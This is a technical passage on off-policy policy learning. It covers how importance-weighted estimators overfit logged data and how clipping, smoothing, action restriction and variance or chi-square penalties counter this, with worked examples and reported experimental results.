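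A policy can shift weight between contexts even more easily when decisions come in sequence, because it can avoid a trajectory by differing from it at a single step. In another of their examples, the first decision is between two treatments. The safe one leads to a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so it is worth 0. The risky one leads to 1 half the time and otherwise to a long series of further decisions that always ends in −5, so it is worth −2. If the series has 19 two-way decisions, there are 524,288 possible sequences, most of which cannot appear in a log of 1,000 patients. A policy that chooses the risky treatment followed by an unlogged sequence gives zero weight to every patient who ended at −5. Its self-normalised estimate is therefore 1, and the optimiser selects it over the safe treatment.

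Shifting the rewards so that none are negative does not solve this problem for self-normalised estimators, because a shift doesn't change how they rank policies. It also doesn't solve it for doubly robust estimators, which weight the residuals r − r̂, because these can be negative whatever the sign of the rewards. Requiring μ to give each chosen action some minimum probability doesn't help much either, because a small log may contain no example of an action that μ takes fairly often. When μ has to be estimated, the estimate can also be too high for actions that doctors would not have taken.

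### Why held-out data can miss the problem

A held-out sample usually reveals when a policy has overfitted to lucky rewards. In the coin-flip case, the policy would match about one in ten new records by chance, and half of those would have a reward of 1, so its estimate would return to about 0.5. A held-out sample is less likely to reveal that a policy avoids a recognisable type of patient, because the policy will avoid that type there too.

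Suppose one patient in five arrives critically ill. The usual treatment saves 20% of these patients and 90% of everyone else. Doctors give one critically ill patient in 1,000 an alternative treatment, which saves only 10%. A policy that gives the alternative to all critically ill patients and the usual treatment to the rest would save 74% of patients, compared with 76% under the doctors. A held-out sample of 500 patients would include about 100 who were critically ill, and there is a 90% chance that none of them received the alternative. In that case, all the critically ill patients have zero weight, and the self-normalised estimate is the survival rate among the other 400, about 90%. The effective sample size is 400, which is large enough to make this estimate look reliable.

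IPS is still unbiased on held-out data. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, IPS would give about 72% in such a sample, close to the true value. With 0 for survival and −1 for death, it would give −0.08, implying that 8% of patients die, when the true figure is 26%. Occasional samples that include a critically ill patient on the alternative treatment, with a weight of 1,000, offset this error on average.

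### Restricting the policy to actions tried nearby

Liu and colleagues' remedy, POELA (Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions), restricts the policy in each state to actions that the log contains for that state or for another state within distance δ. Training then maximises a self-normalised estimate with clipped weights and a variance penalty.

They prove that the weights of the records within δ of any logged state must sum to at least 1 − δLK, where K is the number of actions and L limits how fast the policy's probabilities can change from one state to another. When δLK is below 1, the policy therefore cannot give every record in a neighbourhood zero weight. But the bound never exceeds 1, while the weights in a neighbourhood of 50 records should sum to about 50. As the log grows, the restriction loosens until it permits every action that μ takes.

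The first experiment used a simulator of slow-growing brain tumours under chemotherapy. Each month for 30 months, the policy gave either a full dose or none. The reward penalised drug use and, at the end, increased with how much the tumour had shrunk. The logging policy followed a fixed nine-month schedule with 70% probability at each step and otherwise chose at random. The training and validation sets each had 1,000 simulated patients, and the experiment ran five times. A score of 0 corresponds to random treatment and 100 to the best policy found by online learning.

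In one version the recorded state left out some of the variables that determine how the tumour responds. In the other version the state was complete, as methods that learn value functions require. PO-CRM is the same as POELA without the restriction on actions, and PO-μ instead requires a minimum probability under μ. BCQ and PQL learn value functions. The overestimate is the held-out estimate minus the true score:

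| Method | Score, incomplete state | Overestimate | Score, complete state | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POELA | 95.9 | −1.3 | 89.5 | 5.1 |
| PO-CRM | 77.3 | 15.7 | 63.3 | 30.8 |
| PO-μ | 77.0 | 16.1 | 69.2 | 24.9 |
| BCQ | 13.6 | 80.5 | 82.7 | 14.8 |
| PQL | 19.6 | 74.5 | 100.0 | −2.7 |
| Nine-month schedule | 68.1 | – | 68.1 | – |

The held-out estimates were badly wrong for most methods but close for POELA. POELA's lead in the incomplete version is less certain than it looks, because the scores of PO-CRM and PO-μ have standard errors of about 14 points. The poor results for BCQ and PQL also depend on when training stopped. When Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation estimate instead of the final one, BCQ's score rose to 57.8 and PQL's to 74.8, while POELA scored 92.2.

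The second experiment used MIMIC-III, a hospital database, for the records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, a policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drug doses. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise. Since the records don't show how likely the doctors were to choose each action, Liu and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the 100 most similar cases. They considered only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on the validation set.

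On the test set, POELA's estimated score was 92.3, with a 95% interval from 90.9 to 95.8 and an effective sample size of 437. PO-μ scored 90.2 and PO-CRM 86.9, each with an effective sample size of just under 300. The doctors' actual score was 81.1. Without the minimum effective sample size, PQL had the highest test estimate, 96.3, but its effective sample size was only 1.3.

The test scores on these records can't establish that POELA's policy is better, because they come from the same kind of estimator that proved unreliable in the simulator. A score of 92.3 would mean reducing deaths from about 19% to under 8%. The ranking also depends on how one estimates the doctors' probabilities. When these were estimated with a neural network instead of from similar cases, and the best checkpoint was used instead of the last, PO-CRM scored 85.5 and POELA 85.0.

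The training weights suggest that POELA reduces overfitting without eliminating it. POELA put 2.8% of its weight on patients who died, compared with 0.3% for PO-CRM and 0.1% for PO-μ. A good policy should put less weight on deaths that better treatment would have prevented, but 2.8% would still imply a survival rate of 97%. As expected, when δ rose from 0.4 to 1.0, the training estimate increased from 91.6 to 99.1, while the test estimate peaked at 91.5 with δ = 0.8 and then fell to 90.2. The effective sample size on the test set dropped from 1,278 to 543 over the same range.

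## Clipping and smoothing the weights

IPS estimates are noisy mainly because a few records can have very large weights, so an obvious remedy is to limit the weights. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, replaces each weight w with min(w, M), where M is a fixed cap:

V̂_M(π) = (1/n) Σ_i min(w_i, M) r_i

This is called truncation or, more often, clipping.

### Variance, bias and the best cap

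Since min(w, M)² is never more than M·w, rewards between 0 and 1 give

Var(V̂_M) ≤ (1/n) E_μ[min(w, M)² r²] ≤ (M/n) E_μ[w r²] = (M/n) E_π[r²] ≤ M/n

The corresponding bound for plain IPS is (1 + χ²)/n, which can be infinite. The price of the cap is bias. Clipping removes the part of each weight above M, which we can write as (w − M)₊, so

E[V̂_M] − V(π) = −E_μ[(w − M)₊ r]

*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) bounds the size of this bias by χ²/(M − 1) for any cap M above 1. This holds because, wherever w exceeds M, w − M is less than w − 1, which is less than (w − 1)²/(M − 1).

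As the log grows, the variance shrinks but the bias doesn't, so the best cap rises with n. Ionides works out how fast by assuming that the density of the weights falls off like z^−(α+2) at large values z, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. The bias is then of order M^−α. If α is below 1, the variance of plain IPS is infinite and that of the clipped estimate is of order M^(1−α)/n. Setting the squared bias equal to the variance gives

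M = n^(1/(1+α))

For 10,000 records, ignoring constants, the cap is about 464 when α = 0.5 and approaches 100 as α approaches 1. Heavier tails need a higher cap because more of the policy's value comes from records with large weights, so clipping them introduces more bias. When α is above 1, plain IPS already has finite variance, and clipping improves it only slightly.

Since α is usually unknown, Ionides recommends a default cap of M = √n. If χ² is finite, the bias is then at most χ²/(√n − 1), which shrinks as fast as the standard error. One can also use the log to estimate the squared bias and variance at each cap, and choose the cap with the smallest sum. In a test with two normal distributions, both methods came close to the best possible cap. A cap of n^0.25 produced too much bias in large samples, and n^0.75 left too much variance.

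### Why the sign of the reward matters

If rewards are never negative, the bias formula implies that a clipped estimate is too low on average. This error is fairly safe for a maximiser, because the main danger is choosing a policy whose value it overestimates. If rewards are negative, clipping removes part of the penalty for bad outcomes, so the estimate is too high, especially for policies far from μ.

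Swaminathan and Joachims rescale their losses to lie between −1 and 0, where a loss of −1 is a reward of 1. Clipping makes the estimated loss too high, and so the estimated reward too low. The same range would be dangerous for rewards, because clipping would then make the estimated reward too high.

The earlier example of a news site with 10,000 logged visits illustrates both cases. The near-copy of μ had a true click rate of 6%, while the luckiest distant policy had a true rate of 4% but got 12 clicks from about 100 matching records, each with weight 100. Suppose that the near-copy gives weight 1.32 to the better half of the articles and 0.68 to the other half. The estimates at different caps are then about:

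| Cap | Near-copy | Lucky distant policy | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 6.0% | 12.0% | Distant |
| 60 | 6.0% | 7.2% | Distant |
| 40 | 6.0% | 4.8% | Near-copy |
| 10 | 6.0% | 1.2% | Near-copy |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.1% | Near-copy |

If a click instead scores 0 and no click scores −1, the true values are −0.94 for the near-copy and −0.96 for the distant policy. With a cap of 40, the near-copy's estimate is still about −0.94, but the distant policy's is −0.35 because its 88 matching records without a click each count 40 times instead of 100. The cap corrected the ranking when rewards were positive, but with these rewards it makes every distant policy look far better than the near-copy.

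Even with positive rewards, the cap lowers the estimates of distant policies whether they are good or just lucky. A distant policy with a true click rate of 10% would be estimated at about 4% with a cap of 40, so it would also lose to the near-copy. Ionides's default cap of √10,000 = 100 would change nothing here, because no weight in the log exceeds 100. That default is meant for estimating one fixed quantity, and a search over 1,000 noisy candidates may need a lower cap.

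### What clipping cannot do

Clipping reduces the gain from propensity overfitting but doesn't remove it. In the coin-flip example, a cap of 5 lowers the highest IPS estimate from 5 to 2.5, which is still far above the true value of 0.5. A policy now reaches the highest estimate by giving each logged action that had a reward of 1 a probability of only 50%, and raising that probability to 100% doesn't change the estimate.

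Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning*, point out that the gradient is zero when all of a policy's weights are above the cap. Such a policy gains nothing by moving further from μ, but it also gains nothing by moving back. If only some weights are above the cap, the remaining records can move the policy further without any resistance from the clipped ones. (PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, also clips importance weights, but its purpose is to limit how far each update moves the policy.)

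A cap that is too low makes policies indistinguishable. Swaminathan and Joachims note that if every weight is above the cap M, every policy has the same estimate, M times the average logged reward. With a cap of 1 and non-negative rewards, no policy can have a higher estimate than the logging policy μ, since min(w, 1)·r is never more than r.

Aouali and colleagues construct a case in which clipping makes the learner return almost the same policy that collected the data. There are 100 actions and no contexts. Action 1 has a mean reward of 0.1, and the mean falls by 0.001 with each further action. The logging policy picks action 50, which has a mean reward of 0.051, 95% of the time and divides the other 5% equally among the rest. When evaluating a policy that always picks one of these other actions, each record of that action has a weight of 1,980. With 50,000 records and the weights capped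 at 100, the estimate for action 1 averages only 0.005, compared with 0.051 for action 50, so the learner chooses action 50.

Plain IPS would do better here, even though its estimates are very noisy because each rare action appears only about 25 times. The action with the highest IPS estimate would still be worth about 0.08 on average. The rarely tried actions are about as good as action 50 on average, so picking one because of a lucky estimate loses little, whereas on the news site every distant policy was worse than μ. Whether clipping helps therefore depends partly on how good the unexplored policies are, which we may not be able to tell from the log.

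Swaminathan and Joachims recommend choosing M on held-out data, and suggest the ratio of the largest logged propensity to the smallest as a natural value. In the 100-action example this ratio is about 1,880, high enough for action 1 to have the higher expected estimate. On the news site all propensities are equal, so the ratio gives a cap of 1, and no policy can then have a higher estimate than μ.

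### Smoothing the propensity

Aouali and colleagues' alternative, exponential smoothing, raises the propensity to a power α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to Ionides's α):

w_α = π(a|x) / μ(a|x)^α

Setting α = 1 gives plain IPS, and smaller values reduce the weights of rare actions without making the objective flat. With α = 0.94, the weight of 1,980 falls to about 1,260. The estimate for action 1 then averages 0.063, still above action 50's 0.051. For rewards between 0 and 1, the absolute bias is at most the mean of 1 − μ^(1−α) under π.

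A PAC-Bayes bound on the smoothed estimator's error represents a policy as a probability distribution Q over deterministic decision rules. The bound depends on KL(Q‖P), where P is a distribution chosen before seeing the data, as well as on the bias and a term similar to the mean square of the smoothed weights. It applies even to plain IPS. Earlier bounds for clipped estimators grow in proportion to the cap, so they become useless as the cap is removed.

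Implicit exploration instead adds a constant γ to the propensity:

w_γ = π(a|x) / (μ(a|x) + γ)

No weight can then exceed 1/γ. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, show that the bias is exactly −γC_γ(π), where

C_γ(π) = E_x [ Σ_a π(a|x) r(x,a) / (μ(a|x) + γ) ]

"Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right" treats overestimates and underestimates separately, because with non-negative rewards an importance-weighted estimate can be far too high but never below zero. The paper adds a constant γ to the denominator of each weight and proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of K policies is overestimated by more than ln(K/δ)/(2γn), where n is the number of logged samples. This bound holds however far a policy is from the logging policy μ.

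The proof is short. Write z for w r. When r is between 0 and 1,

π r/(μ + γ) ≤ z/(1 + γz) ≤ ln(1 + 2γz)/(2γ)

Multiplying the last expression by 2γ and taking the exponential gives 1 + 2γz. Its mean is 1 + 2γV(π), which is at most e^(2γV(π)). Since the records are independent, Markov's inequality implies that a given policy's estimate exceeds its true value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2γnε). Summing this probability over K policies gives the bound.

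Adding a similar limit on the underestimate of the best policy, Gabbianelli and colleagues bound the loss from choosing the highest estimate:

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ln(2K/δ)/(γn) + 2γC_γ(π*)

The data only need to cover the policy π* well. Most earlier guarantees required μ to give every action some minimum probability in every context.

When logging is uniform, μ + γ is the same for every record, so implicit exploration multiplies every policy's estimate by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Exponential smoothing does the same. On the news site, with 1,001 policies and δ = 0.05, the recommended γ is √(ln(2K/δ)/n), or about 0.033. Implicit exploration then lowers the lucky policy's estimate from 12% to 2.8% and the near-copy's from 6% to 1.4%, so the lucky policy is still selected. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the loss is below about 12 percentage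 points.

### Smoothing the weighted reward

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, looked for the estimator with the tightest lower bound on a policy's value. If the bound uses only the mean and mean square of the weighted rewards, the best choice is to clip the product w r at 1/λ, where λ is a positive constant. For rewards of 0 or 1, this is ordinary clipping with M = 1/λ. A bound that uses all the moments leads to logarithmic smoothing:

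V̂_λ(π) = (1/n) Σ_i ln(1 + λ w_i r_i) / λ

The logarithmic estimate hardly changes small weighted rewards. Large ones grow only logarithmically, but they keep growing, so the objective never becomes completely flat. The same logarithm appears in the proof for implicit exploration. With λ = 2γ, the logarithmic estimate is therefore at least as high as the implicit-exploration estimate and has the same limit on overestimates, so Sakhi and colleagues' lower bound is always at least as tight as the one from implicit exploration.

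The bias and variance depend on

S_λ(π) = E_μ[ (w r)² / (1 + λ w r) ]

The estimate is too low by at most λS_λ on average, and its variance is at most S_λ/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, S_λ never exceeds 1 + χ². The loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimate is at most

λS_λ(π*) + 2 ln(2K/δ)/(λn)

The smoothing has to be stronger when there are more candidate policies. On the news site, the paper's recommended λ for choosing among 1,001 policies is about 0.046, so a click with weight 100 counts as only 37. The lucky policy's estimate is then 4.5%, and the near-copy wins with 5.8%. With λ = 1/√n = 0.01, the value the paper uses when evaluating a single policy, the lucky policy wins with 8.3%.

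None of these finite-class guarantees helps with a policy class that can fit every record. With ten actions and 1,000 distinct contexts, there are 10^1000 deterministic policies, so ln K is about 2,300, more than twice the number of records. PAC-Bayes bounds replace ln K with KL(Q‖P), which keeps the learned policy close to a reference. To use one, Sakhi and colleagues switch to a version that is linear in π:

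(1/n) Σ_i π(a_i|x_i) ln(1 + λ r_i/μ(a_i|x_i)) / λ

This version smooths only the propensity, so with uniform logging and rewards of 0 or 1 it also leaves the IPS ranking unchanged. Any protection then has to come from the KL term.

### How the methods compare

Sakhi and colleagues measured the gap between each lower bound and the true value on the kropt dataset, as a percentage of the true value. With 256 records, the gap was 36.2% for logarithmic smoothing, 37.3% for implicit exploration and 91.7% for an older bound for clipped IPS. With 16,384 records, the gaps were 3.5%, 4.1% and 13.8%. Implicit exploration therefore achieved most of logarithmic smoothing's improvement over the older bound.

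They also compared ways of choosing among four policies, including μ, in 110 tests on 11 datasets. Choosing by plain IPS or a self-normalised estimate sometimes selected a policy worse than μ, but choosing by a lower bound never did. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as the self-normalised estimate. In 200 tests of learning a new policy, its linear version achieved 36.8% of the possible improvement over μ, about the same as implicit exploration.

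Gabbianelli and colleagues trained policies to recognise letters and found that smoothing the propensity with implicit exploration performed almost identically to clipping it, which replaces every propensity below γ with γ. Both worked well over a wide range of γ when μ was reasonably good. When μ favoured bad actions, implicit exploration got worse as γ increased, because the smoothing kept the learned policy closer to μ.

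Aouali and colleagues found a similar pattern on image datasets. An α of about 0.7 worked best when μ was mediocre, while almost no smoothing was needed when μ was good. Their method beat earlier ones except when logging was uniform. But each method optimised its own bound, so these results don't isolate the effect of smoothing. Aouali later developed a common PAC-Bayes framework for clipping, exponential smoothing and implicit exploration to make such comparisons fairer.

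Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, address weighted rewards with infinite variance. Their estimator applies the logarithm to the whole sample instead of each record:

V̂_LSE(π) = (1/λ) ln( (1/n) Σ_i e^(λ w_i r_i) ), with λ < 0

A very large weighted reward has little further influence because its exponential term is almost zero. If the weighted rewards have a finite moment of order 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1, the loss shrinks at the rate n^(−ε/(1+ε)). In a simulation with heavy-tailed rewards, the estimator's mean squared error was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for logarithmic smoothing, 1.84 for implicit exploration and 134 for clipped IPS.

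The differences were much smaller when Behnamnia and colleagues trained policies to classify handwritten characters, unless the recorded propensities were wrong. The table gives the percentage of characters classified correctly:

| Logging policy | Propensities | Log-sum-exponential | Exponential smoothing | Implicit exploration | Linear logarithmic smoothing | μ itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
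| Better | Exact | 88.5 | 88.6 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 88.1 |
| Better | Very noisy | 86.1 | 85.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| Weaker | Exact | 88.6 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 79.4 |
| Weaker | Very noisy | 82.2 | 81.1 | 77.5 | 78.4 | 79.4 |

All four methods matched or improved on μ when the propensities were exact, and the choice between them mattered little. They all did worse than μ when the propensities were very noisy and the data came from the better logging policy.

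*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies hard clipping to a doubly robust estimator. Where the weight exceeds a threshold, the estimator drops the weighted correction and uses only the reward model's prediction. The paper derives a formula for the threshold that minimises the mean squared error of each policy's estimate, so the threshold changes with the policy during optimisation. It also proves that reducing the worst mean squared error across policies tightens a bound on the loss of the chosen policy. However, mean squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Because the correction r − r̂ can be negative, dropping it may raise the estimate, so this kind of clipping does not necessarily prevent the optimiser from choosing an overestimated policy.

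## Variance penalties and their link to chi-square

Clipping makes the estimates less noisy, but some remain far less precise than others, and the optimiser still ranks policies by their estimates alone. Swaminathan and Joachims proposed subtracting from each estimate a penalty that grows with its standard error. They called this counterfactual risk minimisation, where "risk" means expected loss.

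### From a confidence bound to a penalty

The principle starts from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds a mean using a variance computed from the sample itself. Let X_1, …, X_n be independent draws between 0 and 1, with average X̄ and sample variance S². With the constants in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

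E[X] ≥ X̄ − √( 2S² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The inequality comes from Maurer and Pontil (2009), *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, who used it to penalise variance in ordinary supervised learning. They argue that, with this penalty, the loss from choosing the wrong predictor in some situations shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. When the best predictor has almost no variance, the square-root term nearly vanishes, leaving only the last term.

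Weighted rewards can exceed 1, so we have to clip and rescale them first. With rewards between 0 and 1, let u_i = min(w_i, M) r_i, which lies between 0 and M. Apply the inequality to u/M and multiply the result by M. Since Var(u/M) = Var(u)/M², the cap cancels from the square-root term:

E[u] ≥ ū − √( 2 Var(u) ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7M ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Clipping can only lower a non-negative reward, so V(π) is at least E[u], and the right-hand side is also a lower bound on V(π).

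This covers one policy fixed in advance. For K candidates we can replace δ with δ/K. Swaminathan and Joachims's Theorem 1 also covers infinite policy classes. It replaces K with a covering number N, roughly the number of representative policies needed for every policy in the class to have nearly the same clipped, weighted rewards as one of them. For at least 16 records, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

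V(π) ≥ ū − √( 18 Var(u) Q / n ) − 15MQ/(n − 1), where Q = ln(10N/δ)

The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which one has the highest bound. Replacing √(18Q) with an adjustable constant λ gives the training objective:

maximise ū − λ √( Var(u)/n )

In other words, the optimiser maximises the estimate minus λ standard errors.

On the news site with 10,000 logged visits, the lucky distant policy has an estimate of 12% with a standard error of 3.46 percentage points, and the near-copy of μ has an estimate of 6% with a standard error of 0.27 points. The near-copy scores higher for any λ above about 1.9. The Bernstein bound for 1,001 candidates with δ = 0.05 gives λ = √(2 ln 40,040), or about 4.6, so the lucky policy scores −3.9% and the near-copy 4.8%. With M = 100, the last term of the bound is about 25 percentage points, so the bound is useful here only for ranking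 the two policies, not for estimating their actual click rates.

### Training in small batches

Swaminathan and Joachims's algorithm, POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models), learns policies of the form π(a|x) ∝ exp(θ·φ(x,a)), where φ lists features of the context and action. The difficulty is that a standard deviation is not a sum over records, so a small batch doesn't give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. POEM therefore replaces it with an upper bound that is a sum. If the current policy has mean ū₀ and standard deviation s₀, then for any other policy

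√Var(u) ≤ s₀/2 + Σ_i (u_i − ū₀)² / (2(n − 1)s₀)

The proof uses the facts that a concave function such as the square root lies below its tangent and that the sum of squared deviations is smallest around the sample's own mean. The bound holds with equality at the current policy. POEM trains on this bound in small batches and recomputes ū₀ and s₀ after each pass through the log.

The gradient shows how the penalty works on individual records. Without the penalty, the objective's gradient is the average of the gradients of the u_i. With it, each record's gradient gets multiplied by approximately

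1 − λ(u_i − ū₀)/(s₀√n)

This factor is negative when a weighted reward is far above average. For the lucky policy with λ = 4.6, the threshold is about 75 and each click has a weighted reward of 100, so the optimiser would reduce the probability of the clicked articles. Hard clipping only removes the incentive to raise such probabilities further.

To test POEM, Swaminathan and Joachims produced logs from TMC and three other labelled datasets as described earlier, with a weak model as μ and four passes through each training set. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item over ten runs. "Full labels" is a model trained on the correct labels.

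| Dataset | Labels per item | μ | IPS | POEM | IPS, small batches | POEM, small batches | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 6 | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 1.519 | 1.143 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 14 | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 4.614 | 4.517 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 22 | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 3.023 | 2.522 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 4 | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 1.118 | 0.996 | 0.222 |

POEM beat clipped IPS by a statistically significant margin on every dataset, but the size of the improvement varied a lot. With full-batch training, the penalty removed 22% of the errors on TMC but only 0.3% on LYRL. Small batches cut the training time on TMC from 950 seconds to 276 but somewhat reduced accuracy.

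Swaminathan and Joachims chose λ using IPS estimates on a held-out quarter of the log, so these results don't test the value of λ given by the theorem. They also varied how random μ was. As μ became nearly deterministic, POEM lost its advantage and reproduced μ's most likely predictions.

### Bounding the variance with chi-square

Unlike a penalty on the sample variance, the earlier bound on the variance of IPS does not depend on the rewards in the log. It is (1 + χ²)/n for rewards between 0 and 1, and R²(1 + χ²)/n for rewards of at most R in absolute value. A penalty on χ² therefore limits the noise in the estimate whatever rewards the log contains.

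Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) proved in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that learning from weighted data is possible even with unbounded weights, provided that the mean squared weight is finite. They relate this condition to the Rényi divergence, whose order-2 version is log E_μ[w²], or log(1 + χ²). In their setting, the weights correct for the difference between the training and test distributions, so they don't depend on the predictor, whereas in policy optimisation the weights change with every candidate policy.

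Metelli, Papini and colleagues, in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, built an algorithm, POIS, on the variance bound. They use Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability that an estimate with variance v exceeds its mean by t or more to v/(v + t²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − R √( (1 − δ)(1 + χ²) / (δn) )

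POIS maximises V̂ − λ√((1 + χ²)/n). Because 1 + χ² is the exponential of the Rényi divergence, the penalty grows exponentially with that divergence rather than in proportion to it. The penalty is roughly λ divided by the square root of the effective sample size.

Cantelli's inequality requires only a finite variance, which suits heavy-tailed weights, but its guarantee is much weaker than Bernstein's when there are many candidate policies. Covering 1,001 policies with δ = 0.05 raises the multiplier √((1 − δ)/δ) to about 141, compared with 4.6 in the Bernstein bound. Metelli and colleagues' theorem covers a single policy fixed in advance, but POIS uses the bound to choose the policy, and in practice λ is a tuning parameter.

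POIS alternates between collecting a batch of trajectories and improving the policy on that batch. In one version, the policy chooses actions at random, and POIS estimates the trajectory's 1 + χ² by multiplying the 1 + χ² values at the visited states. In the other, the policy is deterministic, but POIS draws its parameters from a normal distribution at the start of each episode, so it can calculate the divergence exactly.

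Metelli and colleagues compared POIS with PPO and TRPO, another algorithm that limits the size of each update. With linear policies on five simulated control tasks, both versions of POIS clearly outperformed the other algorithms at balancing a pole on a cart but did worse than them on the inverted pendulum. POIS gives a whole trajectory one weight, so it can't credit a good action in a trajectory that turned out badly. With neural-network policies, the version with random actions came close to TRPO, scoring 4,843 against 4,870 on the cart task and 88.7 against 96.0 on a swimming task. Drawing all of a large network's parameters at random made χ² so sensitive that the updates became too cautious, so they replaced χ² with an effective sample size computed from the sampled weights.

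"Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling" (POIS) also reports results for different penalty strengths on the cart task. Performance was best at δ = 0.4, which nominally means a 40% chance that the bound fails. With δ = 0.2, the effective sample size stayed high, but the policy changed too little to perform as well. With δ = 1, which removes the penalty, the weights varied widely and performance was also worse. Across the five tasks, the best δ for this version ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, so the theory gives little help in setting λ. POIS also collects new data after every round, so it can correct overestimates as online learners do.

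The choice between chi-square and KL matters less for small updates. Metelli and colleagues show that if the policy's parameters change by a small vector Δ, χ² is approximately ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. KL is approximately half of χ² in this case.

### The penalty as a worst case over reweighted data

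There is another way to derive the variance penalty, without a confidence bound. Suppose an adversary can change how much each record counts. Record i receives a share q_i of the total instead of 1/n. The shares can't be negative, must sum to 1, and must satisfy

(1/n) Σ_i (n q_i − 1)² ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the chi-square divergence of the reweighted log from the original. Write n q_i = 1 + d_i. The d_i sum to zero, so

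Σ_i q_i u_i = ū + (1/n) Σ_i d_i (u_i − ū) ≥ ū − s√ε

where s is the standard deviation of the u_i, computed with n in the denominator. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when d_i = −√ε (u_i − ū)/s, which means that the adversary takes weight from the records with the highest weighted rewards and gives it to the others. Setting ε = λ²/n turns the worst mean into the estimate minus λ standard errors, apart from the negligible difference between n and n − 1.

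Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019) made this connection between POEM and robust optimisation in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. They also applied a result by Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, which implies that many other divergences, including KL, lead to the same penalty when the log is large.

The adversary's limit ε caps the chi-square divergence between an imaginary log and the real one. With λ = 4.6 and 10,000 records, ε is only about 0.002, and a larger value would give the adversary more freedom. This divergence is different from χ²(π‖μ), which measures how differently two policies act and is 99 for a distant policy on the news site. A penalty on χ²(π‖μ) restricts the policy.

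The formula is exact only while the adversary's ideal shares are all non-negative, which requires √ε (u_max − ū) ≤ s. For the lucky policy, this condition fails when λ exceeds about 3.5. At that point the adversary has removed all 12 clicks, so the worst mean is zero and stays there for larger λ, even though the penalty formula gives −3.9% at λ = 4.6.

Faury and colleagues also tried limiting the adversary by KL instead of chi-square. The worst shares are then proportional to exp(−u_i/γ), so a smaller γ takes more weight away from high weighted rewards. If γ is fixed instead of the limit on KL, the same calculation gives Behnamnia and colleagues' log-sum-exponential estimator, with their λ equal to −1/γ. A version that adjusted γ during training beat POEM on three of the four datasets, averaged over 20 runs. It got 1.128 labels wrong on Scene, compared with 1.157 for POEM, 0.783 against 0.918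 on a version of LYRL, and 2.126 against 2.191 on TMC. The methods' results converged as the log grew, as the theory predicts.

### Where the two penalties disagree

Suppose the news site has one more candidate, which picks at random among ten popular articles. It matches about 1,000 records, each with weight 10, and 90 of them have clicks. The scores below subtract either λ standard errors or λ√((1 + χ²)/n) from the estimate:

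| Policy | Estimate | χ² | Standard error | Variance penalty, λ = 2 | χ² penalty, λ = 2 | χ² penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 5.0% | 0 | 0.22 | 4.6% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Near-copy | 6.0% | 0.1 | 0.27 | 5.5% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Ten popular articles | 9.0% | 9 | 0.94 | 7.1% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Lucky distant policy | 12.0% | 99 | 3.46 | 5.1% | −8.0% | 2.0% |

With λ = 2, the variance penalty selects the policy with ten popular articles and the χ² penalty selects the near-copy. The χ² penalty allows for rewards as large as 1 on every record, but clicks are rare, so it overstates the standard error by a factor of three to four. Reducing λ to 1 corrects the ranking here. In general, the right adjustment depends on the rewards, and the variance penalty makes it automatically.

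The disadvantage of the variance penalty is that a policy can reduce its estimated variance by avoiding the logged data. On the news site, about 18 of the 1,000 distant policies match no clicks at all. Their estimates and standard errors are both zero, so they score zero for any λ. With λ = 25, the other policies in the table all have negative scores, so one of these 18 wins. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore recommend keeping λ small enough for μ itself to score better than a policy that avoids the data, which here means below about 23. The exact robust objective avoids the problem when rewards are non-negative, because the adversary can't push any policy's worst-case mean below zero. A policy that avoids the data can then at best tie for first place.

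A large χ² penalty instead makes the optimiser choose μ, because μ is the only policy with χ² = 0. This works if the penalty covers every action π might take, which requires knowing μ's probability for each of them. Averaging w² over only the logged actions brings back the incentive to avoid those actions, since a policy that gives them all zero probability makes the average zero.

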